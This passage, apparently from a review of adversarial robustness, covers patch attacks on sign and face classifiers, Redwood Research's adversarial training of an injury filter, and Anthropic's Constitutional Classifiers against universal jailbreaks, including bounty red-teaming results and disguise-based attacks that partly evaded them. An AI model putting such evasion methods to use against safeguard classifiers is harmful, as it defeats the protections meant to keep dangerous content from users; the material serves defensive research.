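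In their results, accuracy also depended heavily on the length of the test attack. A network trained on patches in random positions classified 81.9% of attacked pictures correctly after 100 attack steps, but only 42.8% after 1,000. Rao and colleagues add that the patch in the earlier face and sign tests was fairly weak because a single design had to work on many pictures. Patches made for a single picture are stronger.

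In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), including two members of the original team, report a clearer failure. They found that rectangle training gave an 80% improvement against eyeglass frames but failed against a coloured pattern on a face mask. A mask covers much more of the face than the frames do, so this may be the same weakness that appeared with the largest patches.

Digital simulations may also misrepresent the threat. *REAP* (Hingun, 2022) introduced a benchmark of more than 14,000 traffic signs in street photographs, with each patch adjusted to the sign's position, angle and lighting. Patches seemed less dangerous than earlier work had suggested, which fits Wu and colleagues' argument that their figures were a lower bound on robustness to real stickers. Success in simpler simulations did not predict success under these conditions, so a defence that looks best in a simple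 simulation may not be best on the road.

Attackers have meanwhile moved on to changes that don't resemble a patch. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes attacks that imitate rust, snow, lighting and shadows on signs. A shadow can slightly darken a large part of a sign, and neither a small rectangle nor a separate limit on each pixel describes that change well. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) combines adversarial training with changes to the signs themselves. That option exists only where the defender controls the objects being classified, so an antivirus company, which can't redesign malware, doesn't have it.

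### People searching for injuries that a filter missed

It is harder to specify what an attacker may change in text than in an image. The synonym attacks on film-review classifiers stayed close to an existing sentence so that its label would probably stay the same. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, dropped this restriction in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) and let people write anything. They wanted a classifier that would almost never fail, even on unusual inputs.

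Their classifier filtered a language model that continued stories. It received three sentences of a story and one proposed further sentence, and had to reject the new sentence if it introduced an injury to any character. No program can decide reliably whether a sentence does this, so contractors labelled all the data. The first classifier trained on 166,210 examples based on fan fiction, about 10% of them injurious. Three rounds of adversarial training followed:

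| Round | Source of the attacked examples | Training examples | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors writing without help | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | Automatic paraphrases of earlier successes | 12,514 | 21% |
| 3 | Contractors with a tool that suggested word changes | 4,904 | 62% |

After each round, Ziegler and colleagues trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. They removed one original example for every attacked example they added, so that any improvement could not be due to a larger dataset.

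The last column shows how hard it is to keep attacks realistic when the attacker can write anything. Contractors submitted only texts they believed were injurious, but in the first round other contractors disagreed or were unsure more than half the time. A text without an injury fails as an attack, just as a malicious program does if altering it stops it from running. Ziegler and colleagues could still train on such texts because people had read and relabeled each one.

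To measure robustness, they timed how long contractors needed to find an injurious text that the classifier accepted:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, both with the tool and without it. The estimates without the tool are rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes for the hardened classifier. The tool cancelled most of the gain from training. Contractors who had it broke the hardened classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than the 20 minutes others had needed to break the original without it, and neither time would do much to deter a determined attacker.

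Ziegler and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary examples, 2,447 of them injurious. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the injurious examples. They conclude that adversarial training did not worsen performance on ordinary data, but two failures are too few to show a difference. A count of two is compatible with a true miss rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%.

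The classifiers achieved these low rates by rejecting any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.2%, which meant also rejecting about a quarter of the harmless sentences. That rate of false alarms would make an antivirus product useless, but it was acceptable here because the language model could write another sentence, and people who compared filtered with unfiltered stories liked them almost equally well.

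### Redwood's second look

Four months later, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the tone of the team's original blog post had been "too positive". The project had aimed for a system with no detectable failures, but even random sampling found some. A colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a graphic description of a death that the hardened classifier accepted, with an estimated probability of injury of 0.10%.

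The team also found that the classifier had learned little from the attacked examples. At the usual threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation examples harmless, although people had labelled about two thirds of them injurious. Its performance therefore depended mostly on using a very low threshold. Ziegler partly blames the model's small size.

He suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' examples. The test of AIMED on Windows malware could not rule out the same shortcut. The contractors often reused a tactic that worked, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. More frequent updates would have made old tactics useless and forced the contractors to look for new ones. The instructions also rewarded the lowest possible score.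 This encouraged borderline cases, so the training data contained few of the blatant failures that mattered most.

An example made to fool one model can be a misleading test of another. In a discussion below the post, one reader found that GPT-3, a larger language model, recognised the injury in the graphic example when asked to work through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted a different model. A fair comparison would measure how long it takes to find a failure in GPT-3 with the same tools.

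### Classifiers that guard a language model

Companies now use text classifiers to screen what people ask a language model and what it answers. Attackers try to get past them with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give information its developer meant it to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes such a screening system at the AI company Anthropic. The system focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on universal jailbreaks, which work for nearly all questions in a field. A jailbreak that yields only one answer is of limited use to someone who needs help with every step of a long process.

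One classifier reads the user's input and a second reads the model's output as it appears, so that it can stop an answer halfway. Their training data start from a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. A language model writes requests and answers for each category. Attack variants then enter the data in two ways:

- Automatic transformations translate or paraphrase the examples, or put them into the form of a known jailbreak, alone or in combination. The meaning stays the same.
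- Another language model receives descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones.

The developers also add a large pool of harmless text to limit false refusals. The transformations serve as a capability set, but the developers choose them in advance, so applying them resembles counterfactual data augmentation more than PGD training. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, adding more kinds of transformation generally made the classifiers more robust.

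To check whether robustness extended beyond these variants, the team prepared 5,681 jailbreak attempts using techniques not included in the training transformations. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only its usual safety training and under 5% of the time when the classifiers were added. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and by more on chemistry questions. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. These are good results, but the set of attempts was fixed, so the test did not include attackers who could adapt to the finished classifiers.

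Anthropic had tested an earlier prototype against people who could adapt their attacks. It invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak for ten questions and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours, with a wide uncertainty range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. A programming error made one report appear to succeed by letting some text through after the classifier had raised an alarm. Such faults show up only when people attack the whole system rather than the classifier alone.

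However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too restrictive to offer to customers. The strongest evidence from human attackers comes from this prototype, and the evidence for the usable version comes from prepared attacks. On a sample of the participants' prompts, Sharma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 14% of the time with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers.

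### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found weaknesses in the earlier design, including an output classifier that saw the answer but not the question and so could miss an answer that looked harmless out of context. Disguising requests and answers also tends to make the guarded model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguised both, though neither disguised the answer in a way that depended on the question. The attacks lowered a model's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The disguised attack therefore partly stops working, as malware can when it is altered to evade detection, but the wide gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

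The new system evaluates the question and answer together. To save computation, it first uses a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already computed while writing its answer. It sends only suspicious conversations to a separate classifier, then combines the two scores. This helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The probe has to judge an unfinished answer, although the training label refers to the finished one. A harmful and a harmless answer can begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% on that shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the loss at position $t$ the weight

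$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens (words or parts of words), with higher values meaning more harmful, and $\tau$ is 1. If the scores at three positions are −3, −3 and 2, the third gets about 99% of the weight. The probe can thus call a harmless beginning harmless without a penalty. In a harmless answer, one confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, which is appropriate because a single alarm ends the conversation.

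Human testers attacked four versions of the system. A high-risk vulnerability in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
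| Question and answer together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the first paper, but their own version of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the new design. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

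The evidence on robustness is weaker. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The payments, the questions and the guarded model also changed between tests. The phishing competition also showed that the number of queries is a poor measure of effort.

Participants in the bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that got it to answer all eight questions at half the detail. They found no such attack on the version with two classifiers either. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with considerable effort and automated tools, so the programme's failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Cunningham and colleagues also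 thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing various versions, but do not give those results separately.
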